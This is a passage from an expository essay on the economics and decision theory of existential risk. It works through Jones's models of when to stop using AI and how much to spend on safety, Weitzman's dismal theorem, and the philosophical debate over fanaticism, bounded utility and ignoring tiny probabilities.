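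Suppose a planner could keep consumption at today's level forever or gamble between infinite consumption and extinction. With γ = 2, today's consumption has a utility of 6 and infinite consumption has a utility of 7, relative to zero for extinction. She is indifferent when 6 = (1 − q) × 7, where q is the probability of extinction, so she would accept a risk of up to one in seven. With γ = 3, the limit is one in 13. With log utility, she would accept any risk short of certain extinction.

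### When to stop using the AI

In Jones's first model, the planner decides how many years, T, to run an AI that raises consumption at a rate g and has a probability δ per year of killing everyone. He simplifies by letting all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Survivors then consume the same amount for ever. With N people and a discount rate of ρ, expected utility is

EU(T) = e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c), where c = c₀e^(gT).

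Let u′(c) be the utility of one more unit of consumption. Running the AI a little longer adds utility at the rate g × u′(c)c if humanity survives, but it also adds a risk δ of losing u(c). The planner should stop when the two are equal:

δu(c\*) = g × u′(c\*)c\*, and so v(c\*) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c).

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. The planner continues until v(c) equals the ratio of growth to risk.

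N and ρ cancel out of this condition. When L came from counting lives, it rose with the number of future people, but in this model all those people also enjoy the higher consumption. A larger future therefore raises the gain and the loss in the same proportion.

With growth of 10 per cent and a yearly extinction risk of 1 per cent, g/δ is 10, and the results are:

| γ | v(c) | Consumption at the stopping point | Years of use | Total extinction risk |
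|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + log c | 54.6 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

A planner with log utility accepts a one-in-three chance of human extinction to make people 55 times richer if humanity survives. With γ = 2, she stops after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 per cent.

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so all three planners refuse to start. They all switch at a yearly risk of g/6, or about 1.67 per cent, because Jones matched every utility function to the same value of a year of life today. Curvature determines how long they continue once they have started. The log planner is very sensitive to small changes in risk near the switching point. At 1.6 per cent a year, she would run the AI for two and a half years and accept a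 total risk of only 4 per cent.

Jones says his two risk figures are "completely made up". He also chose a generous growth rate, five times the average US rate over the past 150 years.

People with the same γ can disagree because some are richer than others. Someone with γ = 2 who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 years of her own consumption. She would start the AI at any yearly risk below 4 per cent.

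### A single gamble, with and without longer lives

The first model leaves out the growth that would happen without AI. Jones's second model includes it by comparing two permanent futures. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10 per cent a year, but there is an immediate, one-off probability δ that everyone dies. If U₀ is total utility without AI and U₁ is total utility with successful AI, the planner should adopt it when U₀ < (1 − δ)U₁. The highest acceptable risk is therefore

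δ\* = 1 − U₀/U₁.

With γ = 2 and Jones's discount and mortality rates, the future without AI is worth 325 and the future with 10 per cent growth is worth about 342, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/342, or 4.9 per cent. Jones also considers a *singularity*, meaning an immediate jump to infinite consumption, and an AI that halves the death rate to 0.5 per cent a year.

| Highest acceptable extinction risk | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
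|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35.0% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Singularity | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth, mortality halved | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Singularity, mortality halved | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

The cutoffs in the first row imply loss ratios of about 3, 20 and 53. These are far smaller than the earlier figure of 800,000 because AI would permanently raise everyone's living standards, whereas the near-term programme behind that figure saved only 10,000 people.

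For γ = 2, infinite consumption raises the value of the AI future only from 342 to its ceiling of 350. The cutoff of 7.1 per cent is half the one-in-seven limit from the simpler gamble, because ordinary growth would eventually deliver part of the gain anyway. If γ is 1 or less, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction for a singularity. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of the economics literature uses values of γ above 1.

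Longer lives change the result because they raise the maximum value of the future. When mortality halves, the maximum for γ = 2 rises from 350 to 467, and the future with 10 per cent growth is worth 458. Jones describes mortality reductions as "in the same units" as existential risk. In his model, extra consumption soon adds little value, but a second century of life is worth as much as the first, apart from discounting. The cutoffs for γ = 2 and γ = 3 are therefore nearly the same.

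In Jones's singularity case, a planner who cares more about the future is more cautious if AI leaves mortality unchanged. When he lowers the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points, the cutoff falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent for γ = 2 and from 2.6 to 0.9 per cent for γ = 3. Later generations would have become rich without AI, so its advantage is mostly temporary, whereas extinction is permanent. The cutoff approaches zero as the effective discount rate approaches zero.

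But if AI halves mortality, the same change in discounting raises the cutoff to about 91 per cent for both values of γ. The effective discount rate is the planner's time preference, minus the birth rate, plus the death rate. The change lowers it to 0.55 per cent without AI and 0.05 per cent with it, so a constant stream of yearly benefits is worth 11 times as much in the AI future. A planner who is nearly indifferent to how rich people are would then accept up to a 10-in-11 chance of extinction.

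Much of this comes from holding the birth rate fixed, so that lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. Jones also considers a case where the same number of people are born every year but live twice as long. In that case, without discounting, a planner who adds up everyone's welfare would accept a risk of up to 50 per cent.

In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) objects that an AI able to double lifespans could surely change the birth rate too. The post reports a cutoff of 30 per cent for Jones's original model. If AI instead raises population growth from 1 to 2 per cent a year, the cutoff is 52 per cent when welfare is proportional to population, 36 per cent when it depends on the logarithm of population, and 8 per cent under a more sharply curved function. The value of population size can therefore matter as much as γ, but these figures are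 rough. The logarithmic version counts the present population as 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so humanity at the start is worth no more than extinction. A different unit of population would change the result.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who are already alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that AI far more capable than humans could extend this to 1,400 years by keeping their mortality rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching this AI would increase their life expectancy if the risk x that it kills everyone satisfies (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x must be below 97 per cent. If the AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

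In his later models, Bostrom also lets people value each additional year of life less than the one before. He uses a curvature of 0.26, which he describes as typical of the health economics literature. In the simple gamble, this would lower the cutoff only from 97 to about 93 per cent. Discounting future years at 3 per cent would lower it to about 44 per cent, so with curvature this mild, time preference affects the cutoff much more. All these figures rest on the assumptions that success brings lives of 1,400 years and that the only alternative is never to launch. When Bostrom lets people wait while safety improves, the best choice is often a short delay.

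### What the single planner leaves out

Jones also assumes that the planner must use the AI now or never, and he acknowledges that waiting may be better if safety research can lower the risk. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman found that delay can be the best policy when a technology's harms are irreversible. Jones adds that his planner treats the death of 10 per cent of the population in each period as equivalent to a 10 per cent chance of extinction, although many people find the second much worse. If they are right, his cutoffs are too high.

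*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticises this literature for assuming that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, and for not examining what incentives it would have to help or harm them. This criticism affects the size of δ, which Jones leaves open, but not his method of finding the cutoff.

Companies also make these decisions in competition with one another. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence. In the model, firms above a critical market size race even though success has a negative expected value. A government could use Jones's cutoff to decide what risk to allow, but competition might lead a firm to exceed the cutoff even if it agreed with it.

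### How much to spend on prevention

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI as given and asks how much a society should pay to make it safer. An average person divides her income y between consumption and prevention. If she spends x on prevention, the chance of extinction at the end of the period is δ(x). She maximises

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x))βV,

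where V is the utility of the rest of her life and β discounts it. She should keep spending until the last dollar would do as much good as consumption.

Jones assumes a baseline risk of 1 per cent over ten years, and that spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. He sets γ at 2, values a life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. If the initial risk is 0.5 per cent, spending falls to 8.3 per cent of GDP. Giving weight to one future generation as large as the present one raises spending to 29.5 per cent.

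These results are large because the value of a life is high compared with yearly income. Removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to someone whose life is valued at $10 million, which is more than American GDP per person, about $85,000. Jones also notes that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent, though he doubts that this was the ideal amount.

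He then ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges, such as an extinction risk anywhere between zero and 2 per cent. The best spending level averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. In 65 per cent of the runs it was at least 1 per cent of GDP, which Stanford GSB (2026) put at more than $310 billion a year, but in 33 per cent it was zero. In the runs where zero was best, the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

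A planner who doesn't know which run describes the real world has to choose one budget for all of them, and the best single budget differs from the average of the budgets that are best for each run. If the period is ten years and the other inputs follow Jones's ranges, the best single budget is about 12 per cent of GDP. The runs in which prevention works very well outweigh those in which it achieves nothing.

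The discount factor may also depend on the risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a finding by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner that people become more impatient as existential risk rises, and so invest less in reducing it. Jones keeps β fixed, so his model leaves out this effect.

### An argument from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also set aside the value of future generations. They argue that if losing all future people would be overwhelmingly bad, as longtermists claim, governments should demand extreme sacrifices from the present generation for tiny reductions in risk, and no democracy would keep such a policy. They therefore use the tests that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution.

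They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, so some of the catastrophes they count are not existential. They use published estimates for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI to put the risk at about 1.85 per cent over the next decade. They propose a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion and reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7 per cent. About $517 billion of that $646 billion would benefit Americans alive today.

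These inputs are deliberately cautious. With what the researchers consider better estimates, including a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

The weakest input is the reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend their figure of 0.1 percentage points by asking readers to imagine many worlds that fit the evidence and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar. With their cautious values, the package breaks even when it reduces the risk by 0.062 percentage points, about one thirtieth of the total. If the total risk were only a tenth as large, the package would have to remove about a third of it to break even.

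Passing this test shows that prevention is a better use of money than ordinary consumption, but not that it is better than reducing near-term harms. Reducing the risk of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million people worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each, compared with Greaves and MacAskill's figure of about $4,000 for bednets. Even if the package removed the whole 1.85 per cent risk, it would cost about $4,300 for each life saved. The full $400 billion couldn't be spent on bednets at that price, and the best measures in the package would be cheaper than the average. But a donor with a small budget who counts only present lives can accept everything in Shulman and Thornley's argument and still buy bednets. The same applies to Jones's calculation, which compares safety spending with an average American's consumption.

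### Reporting the break-even point

When the inputs are this uncertain, a *break-even analysis* is more informative than a single recommendation. The analyst picks one input, holds the others fixed and finds the value at which the recommendation changes. Readers then only have to judge whether the true value is above or below it. In the condition L > 1/p, for example, the break-even value of L is 1/p.

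For Jones's choice between 2 and 10 per cent growth, one can calculate the γ at which a planner would stop accepting a given risk:

| One-off extinction risk | Adopt the AI if γ is below |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0 |
| 5% | 2.0 |
| 10% | 1.5 |
| 20% | 1.2 |

In a survey that Jones cites, AI researchers gave a median existential risk of 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. At that level of risk, the decision depends on whether γ is below a cutoff that lies between 1.5 and 2. Harsimony puts measured values of γ at around 1.5, so the evidence on risk aversion is unlikely to settle the decision. If AI also halves mortality, a planner would accept any risk below 25 per cent, however large γ is, so evidence about medical progress would be more useful to her than a better estimate of γ.

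Jones's spending model has a similar threshold. He approximates the condition for spending nothing as

ξ × T × WTP < 1,

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years, and WTP is what people would pay to remove that risk, in years of income. With his baseline numbers, the left-hand side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. Without the approximation it is about 4.2, and changing one input at a time produces these break-even values:

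| Input | Baseline | No spending below |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk over ten years | 1% | 0.24% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 12% |
| Share of that removed by one year's GDP | 50% | 15% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $2.4 million |

Any one input could fall to less than a third of its baseline value without changing the recommendation, but errors in several inputs multiply. If the risk, the removable share and the value of a life were all halved, the left-hand side would fall to about 0.5 and the best budget would be zero. An analyst should therefore also report which combinations of inputs reverse the result, as Jones does in a chart of the removable share against the effectiveness of spending.

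*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the same approach to slowing down AI development. It calculates how productive safety research must be for a regulator to keep both a limit on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a maximum delay of 12 months. In its scenario, the most advanced model would carry 57 times the permitted risk without protection, so safety research has to halve the risk 5.8 times. This would take 17.2 months at the assumed rate of progress if the laboratory devoted all its computing power to safety. Development can last at most 30 months, so research must be at least 0.57 times as productive as assumed. The actual requirement is higher, because the laboratory also needs computing power to develop the model.

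Gan reports the risk and the loss to customers separately and does not convert risk into money, so readers can apply their own utilities. One policy that keeps both promises leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent at full speed, and loses 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years. These estimates rely on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the catastrophe meant extinction, a planner with γ = 2 who expected only 10 per cent growth from AI would reject the 8 per cent risk, because Jones's cutoff for her is 4.9 per cent, but she would accept it if she also expected AI to halve mortality.

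## What happens when the catastrophe is given an extreme value or a tiny probability?

In each comparison so far, the near-term programme wins if the pivotal probability is low enough. Some people reject this because they believe no ordinary benefit could justify any added risk of extinction. Others have the opposite concern, because with 10²⁴ future lives at stake the break-even p is 10⁻²⁰, and they don't think such a small chance should decide how anyone spends money.

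### Infinite loss and absolute priority

Someone who thinks no ordinary benefit could justify the risk might set L to infinity. She must then give up the continuity axiom, because no value of q in the earlier lottery would make her indifferent between the gamble and a world where the near-term harm continues.

Suppose for now that state C is impossible, so act X removes all the risk. X then has an expected utility of 0, and N has an expected utility of minus infinity whenever p is above zero. This holds whether p is 0.001 or 10⁻³⁰, and whether N saves 10,000 people or a billion.

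But in the original table state C has a probability of 0.01, so X also has an expected utility of minus infinity. The planner can't rank the two acts, even though X lowers the chance of catastrophe from 0.011 to 0.010. Nor could she rank an act that left a 1 per cent chance above one that left a 99 per cent chance. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, lists this among the known difficulties with infinite payoffs. Another arises if survival might lead to an infinitely good future. An act with some chance of infinite gain and some chance of infinite loss has no defined expectation, so she can't compare it with anything.

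A *lexical* order avoids these ties. The planner ranks acts by the probability of catastrophe and considers the near-term harm only if the probabilities are equal, as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters match. The planner therefore chooses X, because 0.010 is less than 0.011. This order also violates continuity, and it makes near-term harms almost irrelevant, since two acts hardly ever leave exactly the same chance of extinction. A malaria programme would matter mainly through whatever effect it had on that chance.

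Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe the same attitude towards infinite gains. They imagine a future society that is nearly certain infinite value is unattainable. It could build a utopia, but it keeps spending almost everything on research into infinite value because the probability of success never quite reaches zero. They accept that the practical difference may be small today, since whatever helps humanity flourish probably also raises the chance of an infinite gain. But the reasons for acting would still be strange, since the main reason not to smoke might be that if you live longer, someone is more likely to discover a source of infinite value in your lifetime.

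Absolute moral rules have a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* asks how we should judge an act with a minuscule risk of killing an innocent person if killing an innocent person is always wrong.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman derived an infinite expected value from outcomes that each had finite utility. His "dismal theorem" applies to any disaster that could push consumption towards zero, not just climate change.

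He started with the kind of utility function Jones uses, with γ above 1. At consumption level c, the utility of one more unit of consumption is then c^(−γ), which grows without limit as c approaches zero. When γ is 2, an extra dollar adds 100 times as much utility at a tenth of today's consumption as it does at today's level, and 10,000 times as much at a hundredth.

Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve. If the planner knew the curve's width, very low consumption would be improbable enough to keep the expected value of an extra dollar finite. But she has to estimate the width from limited data. When she averages over all the widths that fit the data, she gets a curve with *fat tails*, on which the probability of an extreme result falls only as a power of its distance from the centre. The value of an extra dollar rises exponentially with distance below the centre.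 Exponential growth eventually overtakes any power, so the expected value of an extra dollar is infinite. She should therefore give up any amount of consumption today to guarantee one more unit in the future. More data would make the tails thinner, but no finite amount of data would make the expected value finite.

The expected loss of utility diverges for the same reason. Take γ = 2, and let the probability that consumption falls to 10⁻ⁿ of today's level be 0.01/n⁴. A fall to a tenth then has a probability of 1 per cent, and a fall to a millionth has a probability of about one in 130,000. Each further step multiplies the loss by about ten, but after the first few steps it removes only about half of the probability or less. The sum therefore has no limit unless the planner assumes that consumption can't fall below some floor:

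| Lowest possible consumption, as a share of today's | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| One hundredth | 0.17 |
| One ten-thousandth | 1.0 |
| One millionth | 22 |
| One billionth | 5,700 |

The unit is a year of today's consumption, valued at what an extra dollar is worth now. Nobody has evidence about whether a society could survive on a millionth or a billionth of today's consumption, yet the assumption made about this can change the expected loss more than 250-fold. Weitzman included a floor on consumption in his formal statement and linked it to the value of civilisation's survival. The expected value becomes infinite only as the value of survival rises without limit.

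William Nordhaus, in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), replied that fat tails produce this result only if utility also falls steeply enough as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would pay almost anything to remove a minuscule chance of zero consumption, and societies clearly don't treat asteroids this way. Robert Pindyck argued in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that it makes little sense for the value of an extra dollar to have no limit. With a limit, the expectation is finite even with fat tails, and a thin-tailed distribution can sometimes justify more spending than a fat-tailed one.

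Jones's model provides a possible cap on the loss. With γ = 2, a year of life today has a utility of 6 and being dead has a utility of 0. If nothing is worse than death, no fall in consumption can reduce utility by more than 6, and the expected loss in the example is 0.065. With a thin tail, where each step is a hundred times less likely than the one before, the expected loss would be 0.061. Without the cap, the expected loss was infinite for the original tail and about 0.1 for the thin one.

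A cap of 6 counts only the people who die. A planner who also counts the lives that extinction would prevent needs a much higher cap, and to choose it she has to decide how bad extinction is. She can't get a value for L from Weitzman's theorem, because she has to put one in before she gets a finite answer.

### The case for and against fanaticism

Finite utilities can have similar effects if they have no upper limit. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) describes a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research that has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. Wilkinson defines *fanaticism* as the view that for any sure gain and any probability, however tiny, some finite prize is so large that having that probability of winning it is better than the sure gain.

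Expected utility theory is fanatical if L can grow without limit, because however small p is, X has the higher expected utility once L exceeds 1/p. Tarsney quotes an estimate by Bostrom that the future could hold 10⁵² lives. Even if that figure has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, and the near-term programme saves 10,000 people, L is 10⁴⁶. Under expected utility theory, the planner should then fund prevention at any p above 10⁻⁴⁶.

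Rejecting fanaticism also has drawbacks, as Beckstead and Thomas show with a story about the devil. A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives her ten years with a probability of 0.999. She accepts, and he offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999². Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 trades, she has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living through the night.

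Every trade looked like an improvement, but the final ticket looks much worse than the first. There are three ways out:

- *Timidity*: she refuses some trade because no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a tiny fall in its probability.
- *Recklessness*: she accepts that the final ticket is better. This is nearly the same as Wilkinson's fanaticism.
- *Non-transitivity*: she thinks that each ticket is better than the one before but that the last is not better than the first.

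The dilemma arises whatever numbers the devil offers. A finite series of small reductions leads from certainty to any positive probability. If the planner's ranking is transitive and she is never timid, she must prefer a large enough prize at that probability to the sure thing at the start.

Beckstead and Thomas show that timidity affects choices about modest prizes as well as enormous ones, where it can seem reasonable. Suppose a raffle has a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people. A new mechanism would save 10,000 instead, but with a 1 per cent failure rate, and when it fails it still saves 999. This is surely better. The next version saves 100,000, or 998 when it fails. After 1,000 such changes, the raffle has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving a vast number of people and otherwise saves nobody. Someone who accepted each change must prefer this raffle to the original, but a timid person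 might not.

Recklessness leads to trouble with the *St Petersburg gamble*, which offers a half chance of 2 units of utility, a quarter chance of 4, an eighth chance of 8, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite. This makes the gamble better than any prize it could yield, so a player would give back whatever she won for another ticket. Beckstead and Thomas credit Kenneth Arrow with showing that such gambles also violate continuity when utility has no upper limit. A planner who keeps L finite to preserve that axiom may therefore need to bound her utilities as well.

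Wilkinson thinks we should accept fanaticism. He doubts our intuitions about small probabilities because people handle much larger ones badly. In one experiment, jurors were equally likely to convict on fingerprint evidence whether its false-positive rate was one in 100 or one in a million. In another, many people judged an operation with a 1 per cent risk of permanent harm to be no worse than one with no risk.

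Wilkinson also presents opponents with a dilemma. Suppose that no prize at some tiny probability is better than a sure gain of 100. Either a large enough prize at that probability is better than a sure gain of 1, or no prize is better than a sure gain of any size, however small. In the first case, if we multiply the prize and the sure gain of 1 by 100, the gamble is no longer better than the sure gain. The ranking then depends on scale, which Wilkinson finds hard to justify when the values already measure moral worth. In the second case, there must be two probabilities between the tiny one and certainty, as close together as we like, such that no prize at the lower probability is better than even a trivial gain at the higher one.

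This dilemma is persuasive against anyone who accepts that moral value adds up without limit, but someone who thinks the importance of further lives eventually declines has already rejected the idea that scale makes no difference.

### Putting a ceiling on utility

Expected utility theory permits that view. Tarsney points out that the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms require only that a planner who cares about saving lives maximises the expectation of *some* increasing function of the number saved. The function can level off, as Jones's functions do for consumption when γ is above 1.

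If the ceiling keeps L at or below 500 and p is 0.001, prevention (X) is worth at most 0.001 × 500 = 0.5, while the near-term programme (N) is worth 1. N is therefore better whether the future would contain 10¹⁴ people or 10²⁴, and X could be better only if p were above 0.002. But if the ceiling allows L to reach 5 million, X can be worth as much as 5,000 at p = 0.001. The axioms don't support one ceiling over the other, so a planner needs a separate argument for a low one.

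She also has to decide what the ceiling limits. Suppose she applies it to the total number of future lives, n, using the function n/(n + 10¹²), and expects 10¹⁴ lives if humanity survives. Extinction then lowers utility by 0.99. If humanity survives, saving another 10,000 people adds only about 10⁻¹², because the world is already close to the ceiling. If humanity is about to die out, saving them adds 10⁻⁸. State C has a probability of 0.01, so the expected gain from N is about 10⁻¹⁰, nearly all of it from state C. The break-even p is therefore about 10⁻¹⁰, the same as with no ceiling. The exact match is a coincidence of the numbers, but the example shows that bounded utility need not favour near-term work.

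Beckstead and Thomas criticise bounded views for making long shots of this kind attractive. In their example, the inhabitants of a utopia believe that the past was also wonderful, but can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide its horrors. On a bounded view, it might be better to help a few people only if the conspiracy theory is true than to help everyone if it is false. This is because, if the theory is false, as is likely, the world is already so good that further benefits hardly count.

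A ceiling can also make people extremely cautious about gains. Suppose a coin toss gives you 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. If the value of 10¹⁰ happy years is already close to the ceiling, you would refuse to increase them to 10⁸⁰ in exchange for one more second of misery on tails.

With losses, the effect is reversed. Suppose that the death of everyone now alive has a disutility of 490, and that losing all future generations as well raises this only to 500. The planner would then accept a 97.9 per cent chance of losing both present and future generations, with an expected disutility of 489.5, to avoid the certainty of losing only the present one. Beckstead and Thomas find limits on badness especially implausible, because a further year of suffering doesn't seem less bad when many others have already occurred.

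Finally, a planner may be unsure whether utility has a ceiling. Suppose she is 99 per cent confident that L is 500 and 1 per cent confident in the restricted estimate of 10¹⁰. If she averages them, taking the near-term gain as one unit on both views, her L is about 100 million and she funds prevention. Beckstead and Thomas prove more generally that if she treats moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty and maximises expected utility, any confidence at all in an unbounded theory makes her reckless. They regard this as a possible reason not to treat moral uncertainty that way. She could instead follow the theory she finds most likely, which here favours N.

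### Ignoring small probabilities

Another approach is to keep L unchanged and ignore p when it is small enough. The philosopher Bradley Monton calls this *Nicolausian discounting*, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed in 1714 that we treat very small probabilities as zero. If the planner ignores every state with a probability below 0.005, she ignores state A. N is better than X by 1 in both remaining states, so N is the better choice for every value of L.

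That result depends on how she divides up the possibilities. If she applies the threshold to outcomes, a catastrophe has a probability of 0.011 under N and 0.010 under X. Both are above the threshold of 0.005, so she ignores nothing and funds prevention when L exceeds 1,000. If she instead applies the threshold to five equally likely causes of catastrophe, each has a probability of 0.0022 and she can ignore them all, even though their combined probability is more than 1 in 100.

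Beckstead and Thomas think the usual version of the rule, which ignores outcomes whose probability is below a threshold, fails because any outcome becomes improbable if we describe it in enough detail. Ten happy years may have a probability of one half, but they could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability far below the threshold.

They offer a better version, *tail discounting*. The planner orders an act's outcomes from worst to best and ignores a fixed share of the probability at each end, except to break ties. If that share is 0.005, ignoring the worst outcomes lowers the chance of catastrophe she counts from 0.011 to 0.006 under N and from 0.010 to 0.005 under X, so the difference is still 0.001. Once she also ignores the best 0.005, X wins when L exceeds 990. But if state C were impossible, the entire 0.001 would lie in the part she ignores, and N would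 win for every L.

| How the planner uses the threshold of 0.005 | X wins when |
|---|---|
| She ignores improbable states | Never |
| She ignores improbable outcomes | L > 1,000 |
| She ignores each of five equal causes of catastrophe | Never |
| She ignores the tails, with P(C) = 0.01 | L > 990 |
| She ignores the tails, with P(C) = 0 | Never |

Tail discounting therefore gives a planner more reason to reduce a small part of the risk if they think humanity is in serious danger than if they think it is nearly safe. Under ordinary expected utility, P(C) does not affect the strength of that reason.

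Pooling can also raise a small probability above the threshold. Suppose ten planners can each fund a prevention programme with a p of 0.001, and each programme works in a different state. Each planner would ignore so small a chance and choose N. But a single foundation choosing between all ten prevention programmes and all ten near-term programmes would face a combined chance of 0.01, and would fund prevention if L exceeded 1,000. Pooling over time has the same effect, since an annual risk of 0.01 per cent becomes almost 1 per cent over a century.

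Monton defends discounting on the grounds that each of us lives only once, so we won't make enough choices to expect our long shots to succeed. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and if enough of them take long shots, some will succeed. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues similarly that all but the most risk-averse people would want to maximise expected value consistently across a long series of decisions. These replies work better for medical research than for extinction. Researchers can try again after failing to cure a disease, but humanity can go extinct only once. And if p is 10⁻²⁰, no realistic number of programmes would give a good chance of even one success.

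Another difficulty is that the ranking of options depends on exactly where the threshold lies. A chance of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives that falls just below the threshold is no better than a very slightly larger chance, just above it, of creating one. A planner can't estimate p that precisely for a policy on engineered pandemics. Long shots can also still dominate, because a high enough L outweighs everything else when p is just above the threshold.

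The philosopher Nicholas Smith argues that people with limited time can't distinguish a tiny probability from zero, so a practical rule must tolerate small errors. Wilkinson objects that the same tolerance should then apply to the threshold. If we may ignore any probability below 0.005, we should also be able to ignore one slightly above it, and so on up to certainty.

### Uncertainty about the rest of the universe

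Tarsney's alternative begins with a much weaker principle than maximising expected value. One act *stochastically dominates* another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some levels it is more likely. Tarsney holds that we must never choose a dominated act. In the decision table, neither N nor X dominates the other when L is large, because N is more likely to produce a value of 1 and X is more likely to avoid a catastrophe. The principle therefore seems to permit either choice.

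But the planner is also unsure how much value the rest of the universe contains. If she cares about the total, she has to add this background uncertainty to both acts. When it is wide enough, X can dominate.

We can compare the acts by how likely each is to bring total value up to a given level. The near-term gain of 1 makes a difference only if the background value falls short of that level by no more than 1, which rarely happens when the background is very uncertain. In state A, X adds much more and can make up a much larger shortfall. X can therefore have the higher probability of reaching every level.

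*Exceeding Expectations* illustrates this with a man named Methuselah, who can choose a certain 100 years of happy life or a gamble that will probably give him less. He may reasonably prefer the certain years. But if he also has a box containing an unknown amount of additional happy or unhappy life, neither choice guarantees him 100 happy years. If he is uncertain enough about what the box contains, the gamble dominates.

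Wilkinson gives a condition under which this happens: the background value follows a fat-tailed distribution, such as a Cauchy distribution, whose scale is at least the sure gain divided by the probability of the prize. The scale of a Cauchy distribution is the distance from the centre within which half of the probability lies. When p is 0.001, a scale of 1,000 near-term gains is enough, provided L is also large. If each gain is 10,000 lives, that scale is 10 million lives, which is a tiny amount of uncertainty about a universe that may contain other civilisations. When p is 10⁻²⁰, the scale must be at least 10²⁴ lives.

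This limits how far the planner may depart from expected value. When p is moderately small, she may be required to fund prevention even if she dislikes long shots. When p is extremely small, her uncertainty about everything she can't affect may not be great enough to require this, and she is then free to choose N. The probability below which prevention is no longer required depends on that uncertainty, so it isn't a fixed threshold.

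Wilkinson considers this dependence absurd, and uses it as an argument for fanaticism. Suppose a planner's background uncertainty is about how well life went in the ancient Indus Valley civilisation. If she rejects fanaticism, that uncertainty might require her to choose the risky act now. Yet she might know that, whatever historians discovered, she would no longer consider the risky act better. It seems irrational to need years of research to reach a judgement that every possible result would support.

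According to Wilkinson, Tarsney thinks that background uncertainty about how many inhabited planets the universe contains can require us to take risky options with probabilities of one in a billion, and perhaps much lower. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney concludes that background uncertainty is probably great enough to make existential risk reduction mandatory whenever it has the higher expected value, even for someone who rejects fanaticism, though he adds that other reasonable estimates could reverse this conclusion. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023), he argues that the intuitions against fanaticism, in their fully general form, conflict with three very plausible principles, including that any outcome could be better or worse.

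The calculation for existential risk also assumes that the background value is independent of what is at stake in the choice. This is doubtful when the planner is unsure whether lives are good on average. If she is too optimistic about distant civilisations, she is probably also too optimistic about humanity's future. Because the two values are then linked, she can't add the background to N and X as a separate source of uncertainty, and X may not dominate even if the background is very wide.

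## Which option do rules that use no probabilities choose?

The planner needs a value for p to apply expected utility or the rules that ignore small probabilities. But humanity has never gone extinct, so she has no past cases to count, and her estimate of p may be little more than a guess. Some decision theorists would advise her to leave probabilities out and look only at the outcomes in the table.

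### When nobody knows the odds

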